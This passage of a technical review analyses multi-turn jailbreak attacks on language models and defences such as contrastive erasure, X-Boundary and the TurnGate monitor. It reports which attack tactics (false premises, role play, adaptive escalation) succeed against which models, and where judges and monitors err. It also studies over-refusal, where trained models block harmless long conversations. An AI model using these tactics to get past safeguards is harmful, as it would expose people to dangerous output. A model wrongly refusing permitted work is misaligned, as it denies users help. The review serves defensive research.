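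The testers succeeded on 51.7% of requests against circuit breakers and 75.4% against a second defence, latent adversarial training. Six automated single-message attacks combined had succeeded on only 8.3% and 10.0%, respectively. Across all four defences, human success ranged from 51.7% to 87.9%. These results are dated, since the model and the defences are from 2024, and Li and colleagues suggest that the developers of the defences may not have considered conversations at all. The comparison also favoured people, who could send as many messages as they liked within the time limit.

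The successful attacks became MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks), a public set of 537 conversations with 2,912 user messages. Before releasing it, the researchers removed many conversations about biology, chemistry and computer security, along with all model replies. Later tests can therefore only replay the user messages, which people wrote in response to a different model's answers.

MHJ also includes attacks other than gradual escalation. Its testers labelled each conversation with one of seven main tactics, and only one of these is defined as a series of harmless-looking steps towards a harmful request. Other tactics include burying the request among irrelevant symbols and demanding a particular output format. A model could learn to resist gradual jailbreaks and still fail against these. This may partly explain why the Llama model trained with the decision rule was safe on 99.5% of HarmBench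 attacks in the shared comparison but on only 58.5% of MHJ.

### Different attack families find different weaknesses

SafeDialBench provides some evidence that the attack families do not all exploit the same weakness, so training on any one of them may not be enough. Cao and colleagues had annotators write the user messages, following one of seven attack methods, while they talked to GPT-4 or one of two Chinese chatbots. They then tested 19 other models on the recorded conversations. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated each reply from 1 to 10 on how well the model recognised the risk, handled it and stayed consistent. Each conversation received the score of its worst turn, and a score below 7 counted as a successful attack.

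The researchers compared the seven methods on four of the stronger models. Arguments from false premises, requests that reverse their apparent purpose, and role play were the most effective. Gradual changes of topic and questions that refer back to earlier messages had little effect. GPT-4o resisted changes of topic well but was noticeably weak against false premises and reversed purposes. For such a model, a training set made of gradual topic changes would mostly teach it what it can already do.

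The evidence is only suggestive, though. An annotator who finds false arguments easy to write may produce better attacks of that kind. Nobody trained these models on one attack method and tested them on another, so the results show that each method's strength varies by model, but not how far protection against one method carries over to another. The 19 models are also old by now.

### MultiBreak and more recent models

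*MultiBreak*, from May 2026, is a much larger scripted test, with 10,389 conversations covering 2,665 distinct harmful requests. Its researchers pooled requests from 14 existing datasets and trained three open models to write complete attacks of two to six user messages. They kept the attacks that succeeded against most of a group of open models, retrained the attack-writing models on them, and repeated the process.

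The table shows the percentage of conversations that drew a harmful reply on the first try and within ten tries. Each try replayed the same messages, but the model's answers varied because of random sampling.

| Model | One try, Llama Guard | One try, GPT-4o-mini | Ten tries, Llama Guard | Ten tries, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 95.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.1 | 48.0 | 95.4 | 86.1 |
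| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7 | 69.6 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.8 | 80.4 | 88.4 | 93.2 |

These rates are high partly because the test contains only conversations that had already succeeded elsewhere. When the researchers had their trained writers produce attacks for 50 new requests, without selecting the successes, between 15% and 21% worked on three open models. The selection also raised the share of risky medical, financial and legal advice from 8% of the original requests to 25% of the final conversations. Giving unlicensed financial advice breaks a rule, but it is much less serious than helping to build a weapon.

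The same two judges, Llama Guard and GPT-4o-mini, helped select MultiBreak's conversations and then scored the test. When the researchers added two newer judges, MultiBreak was no longer the most effective dataset against Llama 3.1 8B. The original judges' scores also differed widely on some models. On a small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83.3% of attacks as successful and GPT-4o-mini only 26.6%. For that model, GPT-4o-mini matched human labels on 13.4% of replies. Llama Guard matched them on 77.2%, but it also flagged 60% of the replies that people considered harmless.

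For GPT-5, the researchers developed a separate set of 880 conversations against OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The attack success rate on GPT-5 was 32.4% with Llama Guard as the judge and 54.9% with GPT-4o-mini. The gap between judges was wider on four older test sets, including MHJ, where GPT-5's rates ranged from 0.6% to 8.7% with Llama Guard and from 42.2% to 51.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

If Llama Guard's labels are correct, fresh attacks were several times as effective as old ones, and a developer who relied on the old attack sets would have been badly misled. GPT-4o-mini's labels instead imply that GPT-5 was about equally vulnerable to both. The judges may disagree because GPT-5's safe-completion training can produce limited answers, which a judge may count as harmful. Under either judge, some multi-turn attacks still worked on a deployed frontier model in these tests. OpenAI has since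 released newer models, and these figures may not apply to them.

### Why a scripted test overstates robustness

A scripted attack can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose training has taught the reading assistant to decline the question about alibis. The script still goes on to ask what happens to "the remaining one". Because the assistant hasn't ruled anyone out, it asks which character the reader means, and the judge records a safe reply. A live reader would have noticed the refusal and tried something else.

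Comparing the success rate of scripted attacks before and after training tends to exaggerate the improvement. The person or program that wrote the script was responding to the answers of an undefended or differently defended model. Any training that changes the early answers can make the later prompts no longer fit the conversation, so the script may fail even if a live attacker would find the new model just as easy to break.

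One of the testers behind MHJ had a favourite trick that worked well against two of the defences but hardly ever against a third, then found a different trick that worked reliably on the third. Replaying the earlier conversations would have made the third defence look very safe. The RED QUEEN scripts in *AVISE* likewise worked far more often once a small model adapted the later messages.

The gap is not always so large. ActorAttack, for example, gained only modestly from revising its messages in response to the target's answers. A script can even make a model look less safe than it is. SafeDialBench and RED QUEEN supply recorded assistant replies along with the user messages, so the tested model has to continue from replies that may be more helpful to the attacker than its own would have been. MHJ and MultiBreak avoid this by letting the model write its own replies, but both contain only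 attacks that have worked before.

### Is the advantage of several turns only an advantage of several tries?

In August 2025, Yang and colleagues argued in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* that much of the advantage of multi-turn attacks comes from repeated tries. An attacker who talks to a model for ten turns has ten chances to get a harmful answer, so comparing this with a single message sent once is unfair. If they are right, ordinary single-message training might provide most of the protection, as long as it makes each refusal more reliable.

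*MultiBreak* shows that an attack's success rate depends heavily on the number of tries. On Llama 3.1 8B, as judged by Llama Guard, ten tries instead of one raised the success rate of MHJ from 48.8% to 77.5% and that of RED QUEEN from 7.0% to 33.6%. In the test with 50 new requests, Llama answered 8.0% of the direct requests and 20.8% of the conversations with two to six turns. If every try were independent, an attacker could match the conversations' success rate by sending the direct request about three times.

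But tries are not independent, because a model that has refused a request once is likely to refuse it again. If they were, RED QUEEN's 7.0% would have grown to about 52% after ten tries, but it reached only 33.6%. Repetition also can't easily explain the human results from 2024. Some of the automated single-message attacks refined their prompts over many attempts, yet all six combined still succeeded far less often than people did against two of the defences. Over 90% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench requests took more than one turn, although the testers were free to stop after the first.

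For training data, it matters more whether a refusal learned from single messages holds in conversations. In Sata and Nakayama's experiment, training on whole conversations gave much better protection than training on first messages alone. But first messages were a weak control, because the first message of a gradual jailbreak is usually harmless and so teaches a model little. Pairs built on openly harmful requests would be a stronger control.

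### A method that trains only on single-message pairs

In October 2026, Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues tried this alternative in *Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure for Multi-Turn Safety*. They call their method TRACE, but two unrelated defences described earlier share that name, so "contrastive erasure" is clearer. The training set has only 400 preference pairs, each with one harmful request, a safe reply and an unsafe reply, and it contains no conversations.

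Ordinary DPO on these pairs achieved almost nothing. Across seven multi-turn attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the average attack success rate was 59.9% before training and 58.9% after it. Contrastive erasure changes which words in the replies the training concentrates on. For each token of the safe reply, it compares the probability under a frozen copy of the model with the probability under another copy whose ability to refuse has been removed. The difference between the two log-probabilities, $r_j$, is large for words typical of a refusal. The method then passes part of this credit back to earlier words:

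$$G_j = r_j + \lambda\, G_{j+1}$$

$G_j$ is the credit of token $j$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much credit passes back to earlier tokens. For example, a refusal might open with "I cannot", where $r$ is 1.2 for "I" and 2 for "cannot". If we ignore the rest of the reply and set $\lambda = 0.5$, "cannot" keeps a credit of 2 and "I" gets $1.2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.2$. The opening word now counts for more, which makes sense if the first few tokens decide whether a reply becomes a refusal.

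In the unsafe reply, the method picks up to ten positions where the model's preference for the harmful text has grown most relative to the frozen copy. At each position, it lowers the probability of the harmful word and the most likely alternatives, so that the model can't simply continue with a synonym. It penalizes large updates instead of training on harmless data.

The table gives attack success rates in percent before and after this training. An attack counted as successful if any of the model's replies was harmful.

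| Attack | Type | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench | scripted | 43.4 → 17.6 | 25.2 → 14.6 |
| MHJ | scripted | 68.0 → 22.8 | 63.7 → 17.1 |
| ActorAttack | adaptive | 58.2 → 22.1 | 46.3 → 16.8 |
| RACE | adaptive | 40.4 → 18.9 | 34.2 → 12.7 |
| STAR | adaptive | 61.3 → 43.3 | 64.0 → 24.7 |
| Crescendo | adaptive | 56.0 → 31.3 | 66.7 → 28.7 |
| X-Teaming | adaptive | 91.8 → 34.0 | 95.0 → 76.7 |

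The refusal learned from single messages transferred to conversations and to attack families not used in training, which weakens any claim that multi-turn data is necessary. Most of the effect seems to come from the weighting. Adding only the weights to DPO lowered Llama's average from 58.9% to 41.3%, and the full method lowered it to 27.1%.

However, the researchers trained every competing method on the same 400 single-message pairs, so the experiment does not show that multi-turn data is unnecessary. Nobody has applied contrastive erasure to multi-turn pairs or compared it with a model trained on an equal number of conversations. Multi-turn training by Miah and colleagues brought the same Llama model down to an average of 14.5%, but the comparison is loose because they used different attacks.

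The training also raised Llama's refusals of safe XSTest questions from 5.5% to 17.2%. With a milder setting, Llama refused 12.2% of them and the average attack success rate was higher, at 31.3%. With the strictest, it refused 47.5% and the rate was lower, at 23.6%. General reluctance to answer therefore accounts for some of the improvement, but the milder setting achieved most of it with a much smaller increase in refusals.

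A few published figures look like copying errors. The untrained Qwen3.5 27B has exactly the same success rates as the untrained Llama 3.1 8B on all seven multi-turn attacks. Three competing methods have identical MHJ results, to two decimal places, on Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3.5 9B. These errors do not affect the results for contrastive erasure in the table above, but they make the comparisons with other methods less trustworthy.

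Testing Qwen3.5 9B only with the scripted attacks in SafeDialBench and MHJ would give an estimated attack success rate of about 16%, but X-Teaming, an adaptive attack, succeeded on 76.7% of requests. RACE also adapts but succeeded on only 12.7%, so adaptation alone does not explain the difference. X-Teaming used about 70 turns per request, compared with about three for RACE.

Persistence also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, and its errors were independent, 70 safe replies would produce at least one false success about half the time. The paper includes an example in which the judge marked a refusal as a successful attack. The true success rate against Qwen could therefore be well below the reported 76.7%. The judge can't have been this unreliable on Llama's replies, however, because the reported rate there was only 34.0%.

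### What a guarantee would need

Fengpeng Li and colleagues also work out mathematically when protection would carry over from training examples to unfamiliar conversations. Their main result is an upper limit on the expected number of unsafe replies in an attack, $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\mathcal{R} \le \left[1 - \rho\left(1 - e^{2\varepsilon - \Delta}\right)\right] B + L$$

In this formula:

- $B$ is the risk that the original model would carry in the contexts the attack reaches.
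- $\rho$ is the share of this risk in contexts that match a training example with the same harmful intent.
- $\Delta$ measures how strongly training suppressed unsafe words in those examples.
- $\varepsilon$ measures how much the risk can differ between a training example and the matching conversation.
- $L$ is any risk that training added in contexts without a match.

Suppose training examples cover 80% of the risk, $\Delta = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $L = 0$. The limit then falls by about half, from $B$ to $[1 - 0.8 \times (1 - e^{-1})]B \approx 0.49B$. If conversations differ more from the training examples, so that $\varepsilon = 1$, the exponent is zero and the limit stays at $B$.

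The formula helps explain what more varied training data could do. A new attack family can lower $\rho$ by leading to contexts without a match, or raise $\varepsilon$ by making the same intent look different. Multi-turn examples should help with both if they resemble the attacks people use. But the attack results do not show how large these quantities are for a real model, so the formula gives no numerical assurance. The paper also proves that, without assumptions of this kind, a low preference loss on any finite training set, including one made of conversations, gives no guarantee about other contexts.

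### What a fair test would hold out

A fair test of generalisation has to keep whole attack families out of training, not just some of their conversations. Ma and colleagues could have done this with their existing data by training five more models, each without one of the five training families, and attacking each model with the family it hadn't seen. The results would have measured how much protection carries over to a new family, and shown which families a model has to train on directly because the others don't protect against them.

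The test should use a different attacker model and a different judge from those that produced the training data. Otherwise, a defence can score better by learning one attacker's phrasing or one judge's blind spots. Scores can also vary widely on the same conversations. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B failed on about half of MHJ in the *MultiBreak* tests, on 62% in the shared comparison and on 68% in the tests of contrastive erasure. The judges differed, and so did the scoring rules. The shared comparison scored only the last reply, while the tests of contrastive erasure counted a harmful reply at any turn.

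Researchers should run the attacker against the finished model with a stated budget and report success after one, five and ten tries. They should also train a control model by the same method on an equal number of single-message pairs, because only this comparison can show what the earlier turns add. People should check a sample of the supposed successes, especially for attacks that produce dozens of replies per request.

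## False refusals in long harmless conversations

A reader having a long, harmless conversation about a detective novel with the publisher's AI assistant may ask about the suspects, their motives and their alibis. A reader trying to get the assistant to reveal the murderer would ask many of the same questions. If training has taught the assistant to distrust that pattern, it will wrongly refuse to answer the first reader. There is little evidence on how often this happens, because most studies of trained defences measure false refusals with single questions.

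### How a model can learn the wrong cue

Safety training favours any rule that separates the harmful conversations in the data from the harmless ones, even if the rule has nothing to do with harm. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 attacks of five turns each, all about chemistry or hacking, and 1,000 harmless single questions about everyday subjects. The rule "refuse if the conversation is long" is right every time. Adding 1,000 long conversations about holidays and recipes lowers its accuracy to 67%, but "refuse if the subject is chemistry or hacking" is still right in all 3,000 cases. Training can keep reinforcing each of these rules until the data includes harmless conversations with the same feature.

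Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, found a strong shortcut of this kind. They generated 7,525 Crescendo attacks and trained simple classifiers to predict which would succeed, using only the path each conversation took through a numerical map of meaning. The classifiers scored 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nearly all of this performance came from conversation length, because successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average and failed ones ran to the limit of eight. Removing the number of turns from the inputs barely changed the score, since the classifiers could infer it from the total length of the path. When the comparison used only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70.

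The classifiers compared successful attacks with failed ones, so the result doesn't show how attacks differ from harmless conversations. It does suggest that hiding a cue is not enough. A language model always has access to a conversation's length because it reads the whole conversation, so the training data has to make length uninformative.

*X-Boundary*, the defence that changes a model's internal representations of harmful text, gives more direct evidence that training on attack conversations causes false refusals. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B to disrupt its harmful answers, first using only single-message attack data and then adding data from SafeMTData. The addition lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 63.0% to 15.5%, but raised the average rate of false refusals on four tests from 12% to 31%. All four tests consist of single questions, so conversation length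 can't explain the extra refusals. The model had probably become more likely to refuse questions about sensitive subjects in general.

A conversation's length can still be a sensible reason to look more closely. *THRD* (2026), a defence that needs no training, runs an additional check on the model's replies late in a conversation. This does not harm honest users as long as the check is correct.

### What the harmless conversations would have to contain

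To remove a shortcut, the training data needs harmless conversations that share the suspicious feature and still end in a full, helpful answer:

| Feature of the attacks | A harmless conversation that shares it |
|---|---|
| Many turns | a couple plans a garden over 20 messages |
| Technical vocabulary | a student works out what went wrong in a laboratory accident |
| Gradual approach to a sensitive subject | a novelist moves from the setting of a crime story to how doctors of the period recognised a poisoning |
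| Questions that depend on earlier answers | a patient asks which of "those two" medicines is safe with alcohol |
| A worried person asking about someone else | a teacher asks how to respond to a pupil who talks about weapons |

The most useful examples would match an attack except for the last message. If the same four turns lead to a harmful request in one conversation and an ordinary question in another, those turns don't predict the right reply, so the model has to base its reply on what the last answer would reveal. The 600 sensitive conversations that Miah and colleagues built backwards from harmless questions partly meet this standard.

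The attacks also need to include some that are short and some that use everyday words, or the model can still treat brevity and plain language as signs of safety. Ma and colleagues took their harmless conversations from UltraChat and their attacks from programs and methods built for jailbreaking, so a model could learn to tell the two sets apart by style even when their lengths match.

Fengpeng Li and colleagues point out that training methods meant to preserve helpfulness with a set of harmless examples depend on what those examples cover.

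### Two illustrations of how small error rates add up

**Illustration 1: many turns.** Suppose a model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless messages, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one false refusal in a conversation of $T$ turns is

$$1-(1-p)^T,$$

where $p$ is the error rate per turn. With $p = 0.02$ and $T = 20$, this is $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$. A third of all harmless 20-turn conversations would contain a refusal, although the model answers 98% of messages correctly.

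False refusals are unlikely to be independent across turns. At a rate of 2% per turn, they would affect only 2% of 20-turn conversations if they all fell in the same few, and 40% if no conversation had more than one. More realistically, one conversation in ten might concern a sensitive subject and have a false refusal rate of 20% per turn, while the rest have none. The average is still 2% per turn, but about 10% of all conversations, and nearly 99% of the sensitive ones, contain a false refusal. An average over all users would hide how often the model refuses nurses or security engineers who ask about sensitive parts of their work.

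**Illustration 2: few attackers.** Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and that a model stops 95% of attacks and 2% of harmless conversations. Out of 100,000 conversations:

| | Conversations | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 |

Of the 2,093 conversations that the model stops, only 95 (4.5%) are attacks. Catching every attack would raise this share only to 4.8%. The model would have to stop fewer than one in 1,000 harmless conversations for half of the stopped conversations to be attacks.

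Tests with equal numbers of attacks and harmless conversations greatly overstate how often a refusal is deserved. The model isn't necessarily bad, since stopping 21 innocent users for each attacker may be worthwhile if an attack could lead to many deaths.

### XSB and its multi-turn companion

*Beyond Over-Refusal* introduced XSB, which was used in the shared comparison of eight defences, and a multi-turn test. XSB contains 340 safe and 240 unsafe single-turn prompts of 12 types, including requests to translate an alarming sentence, moral dilemmas, and role play in imaginary worlds. Each prompt has labels for the words most likely to trigger a refusal.

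Human raters found that DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the safe prompts, Llama 3.3 70B 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder 21.1% and Qwen2-VL 7B 27.4%. The paper's text gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL, but that is its rate on role-play prompts alone and was probably copied from the wrong row. All four models are now old. The differences between prompt types are more informative than the averages, because none of the models refused to define a dangerous term, while two refused over 40% of the role-play prompts. Role play is also a common way to attack models, so safety training on role-play attacks could easily make these false refusals more common.

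The multi-turn companion, MS-XSB, has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each. In one, a user learning German asks for translations of sentences, including one about buying weapons. The prompts are harmless within their scenario, but many would be harmful outside it. On average, DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of the first five prompts in a scenario but 56% of all 20, which implies about 51% of the last 15. Qwen2-VL fully answered just under 40% of the first five and 27% of all 20.

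The increase in refusals at later turns may come from missing context rather than from the length of the conversation. The model's input includes the scenario only at the first turn. After that, it consists of the new prompt and up to four of the model's own latest replies, without the user's earlier messages. By the twentieth turn, there may be little or nothing in the input to show that the user wants a question about buying weapons translated, and a refusal might then be correct. The researchers attribute the increase in refusals to replies that gradually drift from what the scenario calls for. Running the test with the full conversation in the input would show how much of the increase remains.

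MS-XSB also doesn't test gradual approaches to a sensitive topic, which matter most here, because its 20 prompts are independent of each other. A model could do well on it and still refuse a novelist who asks about poisons after ten questions about a plot. Role-play jailbreaks commonly open by declaring that everything is fictional, so a model can't rely on the scenario alone and has to consider whether the answer would be dangerous outside the story.

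### X-Boundary: moving refusals away from borderline questions

Asking what methamphetamine does to the body is harmless, but a model's internal representation of the question lies close to those of harmful requests about drugs. Training that disrupts the harmful representations therefore tends to disrupt the harmless one as well. *X-Boundary* tries to prevent this with three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = c_e\mathcal{L}_e + c_r\mathcal{L}_r + c_s\mathcal{L}_s$$

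$$\mathcal{L}_e = \operatorname{mean}\,\big[\cos(h_\theta(x^h),\, h_0(x^h))\big]_+$$

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \operatorname{mean}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert_2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \operatorname{mean}\,\big[\cos(h_\theta(x^r),\, h_0(x^b))\big]_+$$

In these formulas:

- $h_\theta$ is the representation in the model being trained, and $h_0$ the one in the original model.
- $x^h$ is a harmful question with a harmful answer, $x^r$ a harmful question with a refusal, and $x^b$ a borderline but safe question with a helpful answer.
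- $x$ is any example whose representation should stay where it was, including everyday conversations, borderline-safe answers and refusals.
- $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two representations, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative values with zero.
- $c_e$, $c_r$ and $c_s$ are weights that shift during training from the first and third losses towards the second.

The erase loss $\mathcal{L}_e$, like circuit breakers, turns the representations of harmful answers away from their original direction. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ holds the representations of the other examples in place. The separation loss $\mathcal{L}_s$, which is new, pushes the representations of refusals and borderline-safe answers apart until they are at right angles. A pair at 60 degrees contributes 0.5 to this loss, and a pair at 90 degrees or more contributes nothing. The separation loss uses refusals because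 the other two losses together already move most harmful representations towards them.

The table compares ActorAttack's success rate with the average false refusal rate on XSTest, OKTest, OR-Bench and PHTest. All figures are percentages, with the attack success rate first.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 58.5 / 9.4 | 76.0 / 8.2 | 70.0 / 12.1 |
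| SFT | 19.5 / 37.2 | 21.0 / 46.7 | 37.5 / 45.9 |
| DPO | 17.5 / 26.7 | 38.0 / 22.8 | 44.5 / 30.5 |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5 / 34.8 | 15.5 / 31.1 | 15.0 / 45.6 |
| X-Boundary | 16.5 / 14.8 | 17.5 / 11.9 | 16.0 / 19.8 |

X-Boundary protected models about as well as circuit breakers did, with less than half the false refusals. False refusals still rose noticeably on some tests, such as PHTest, where Llama's rate went from 13.7% to 28.7%.

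In an experiment on Qwen that added the training components one at a time, borderline-safe examples lowered the average rate of false refusals from 31% to 19%, and the separation loss lowered it further to 12%. The examples alone helped most on OR-Bench, where the rate fell from 34.0% to 6.3%, but they came from OR-Bench's own larger collection. On the handwritten XSTest questions, the examples lowered the rate only from 20.4% to 18.0%, and the separation loss then lowered it to 10.4%.

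Without the separation loss, increasing the number of borderline-safe examples to 500 nearly cancelled the protection against multi-turn attacks. Adding more everyday conversations, by contrast, changed little in the shared comparison. Harmless examples that resemble the attacks can help or hurt much more than everyday conversations, so their number needs to be chosen more carefully.

It is unclear how far these results apply to long conversations, because the borderline-safe examples are all single messages. If the harmful set contains whole multi-turn attacks, every long conversation on a dangerous subject in the training data is harmful. An appendix suggests that the harmful replies may instead be paired with single-message versions of the requests, in which case the training data contains no long conversations on dangerous subjects, harmful or harmless.

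*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that representations of harmfulness shift during a conversation and often don't align with those from single prompts. A boundary drawn with single questions could therefore be wrong by the tenth turn. The method may also depend heavily on its borderline examples. That would help explain its high rate of false refusals in the shared comparison, where the harmless conversations were mostly about everyday subjects.

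### TurnGate: waiting until an answer would complete the harm

If an honest user and an attacker can send the same early messages, refusing those messages is bound to hurt the honest one. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore look for the first turn at which delivering the model's answer would give the user enough information to carry out the harmful goal. They call it the closure turn:

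$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\,\}$$

Here $x_t$ contains the conversation so far, the new question and the answer the model is about to give. $\mathrm{Suff}$ is 1 if $x_t$ is enough for a capable person to achieve the goal $g$. For a harmless conversation, $t^*$ is infinite.

The closure turn can come before the direct-harm turn. In the detective novel example, the third reply gives two of the three suspects an alibi. A reader who is sure the murderer is one of the three can now identify the murderer, so the third turn is the closure turn, even though the list of alibis looks harmless. If the assistant had only reported what each suspect told the detective, closure would have come later or not at all. A filter that reads only the user's questions can't distinguish a reply that establishes the alibis from one that only reports the suspects' accounts.

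TurnGate is a separate monitor, based on the small model Qwen3-4B, that reads each answer before the user sees it and passes or blocks it. It first learns from labelled turns through SFT. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for blocking at exactly the closure turn and for leaving harmless conversations alone. The training also penalises missed attacks, false blocks and, less heavily, early blocks. In one version, blocking at turn 3 when closure comes at turn 5 gets $3/5$ of the credit for blocking at turn 5.

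The MTID training data comes closer than the other datasets to addressing the wrong-cue problem. Shen and colleagues took 400 harmful requests about chemistry and cybersecurity from WildJailbreak and 400 matched harmless ones that use the same technical terms. An automated agent pursued each request in 20 different conversations, adapting its questions to the answers, which produced 8,000 attacks and 8,000 harmless dialogues. Because both halves share technical terms and the same agent asked the questions, a model should not be able to tell them apart by vocabulary or writing style. However, all 16,000 dialogues come from only 800 requests in two fields, which limits their variety.

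On the part of MTID held out for testing, the monitors performed as follows. All figures are percentages.

| Monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Attacks missed | Attacks blocked too early | Attacks blocked at closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.2 | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Intention analysis with gpt-oss-120b | 97.7 | 4.5 | 63.8 | 31.7 |
| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2 | 35.2 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
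| Qwen3-4B with weighted SFT | 16.0 | 37.9 | 27.8 | 34.3 |
| TurnGate | 16.6 | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 |

Intention analysis stopped 95.5% of attacks, but it also blocked almost every harmless conversation. A test made only of attacks would not detect this problem.

TurnGate offers the best overall balance. Compared with weighted SFT on the same base model, it missed less than half as many attacks and blocked about as many harmless conversations. But it caught most of the additional attacks too early, with early blocks rising by 13 percentage points and well-timed ones by only 7. Judging from the timing scores, the average early block came a little less than halfway to the closure turn, before the user had received enough information to do harm.

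The abstract describes TurnGate's over-refusal as low, but TurnGate blocked one in six harmless conversations in MTID. At that rate, if one in 1,000 conversations were an attack, only about one block in 200 would be correct. This estimate is too pessimistic for ordinary traffic because MTID's harmless conversations are designed to resemble attacks, unlike most real conversations. It may be about right for a chemist or a security engineer who uses the model for work.

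TurnGate seems to have learned something about topic as well as harm. After training only on cybersecurity, it blocked 26.1% of harmless chemistry conversations. After training only on chemistry, it blocked 13.7% of harmless cybersecurity conversations, but did worse at stopping attacks there. Training on harmless examples from one technical field evidently doesn't guarantee few false refusals in another.

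### Refusal or safe redirection

A model can give a limited answer in an uncertain case instead of refusing. Miah and colleagues have their model weigh two hypotheses about the user before it chooses how fully to answer. The helpful rewrites in *Not All Turns Matter* are also limited answers.

The second illustration suggests when a limited answer is the better choice. Of the 2,093 stopped conversations, 1,998 were harmless. If a limited answer gives an honest user 60% of the value of a full one, replacing every refusal with a limited answer would create as much value as about 1,200 full answers, but would also give limited answers to 95 attackers. This is worthwhile unless a limited answer to an attacker does, on average, at least 12.6 times as much harm as a full answer to an honest user does good. Leaking even a small part of instructions that could help kill many people might do that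 much harm, but limited answers on most other subjects probably wouldn't.

Limited answers are harder to keep safe over many turns because an attacker can collect them. The closure turn helps because it depends on everything the user has received so far. In the experiments by Shen and colleagues, a block replaces the answer with a refusal and ends the conversation, but they note that a conversation can stay safe if the model gives only high-level guidance. A monitor could therefore send a blocked answer back to the model for a less detailed version. A mistaken block would then remove some detail instead of ending the conversation.

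Training has to give the model an incentive to redirect rather than refuse. In the shared comparison, the version that could redirect refused fewer harmless XSB questions than the version that could only comply or refuse, but the two versions also had different rewards. Ma and colleagues gave full credit for either a refusal or a safe redirection in an attack, and gave credit only for a helpful answer in a harmless conversation. When the type of conversation is unclear, refusing and redirecting therefore have the same expected reward, so training does not favor the more helpful option.

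Suppose a redirection earned partial credit of 0.5 in a harmless conversation and full credit of 1 in an attack. If the model assigns probability $q$ to an attack, its expected score is $1-q$ for a full answer, $q$ for a refusal and $q + 0.5(1-q)$ for a redirection. A full answer has the highest expected score when $q$ is below one third, and a redirection does otherwise. A refusal would never have a higher expected score than a redirection, so a developer who wants plain refusals for the most dangerous requests would have to give redirection less credit on those requests.

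The existing tests would not show the improvement. The XSB raters counted a reply that changes the subject as a full refusal, and one that declines and then helps as a partial refusal. Both count toward the total number of refusals, although the second may give an honest user most of what they needed. In a fairer comparison, people would read long harmless conversations and rate how much of the user's question each reply answered.
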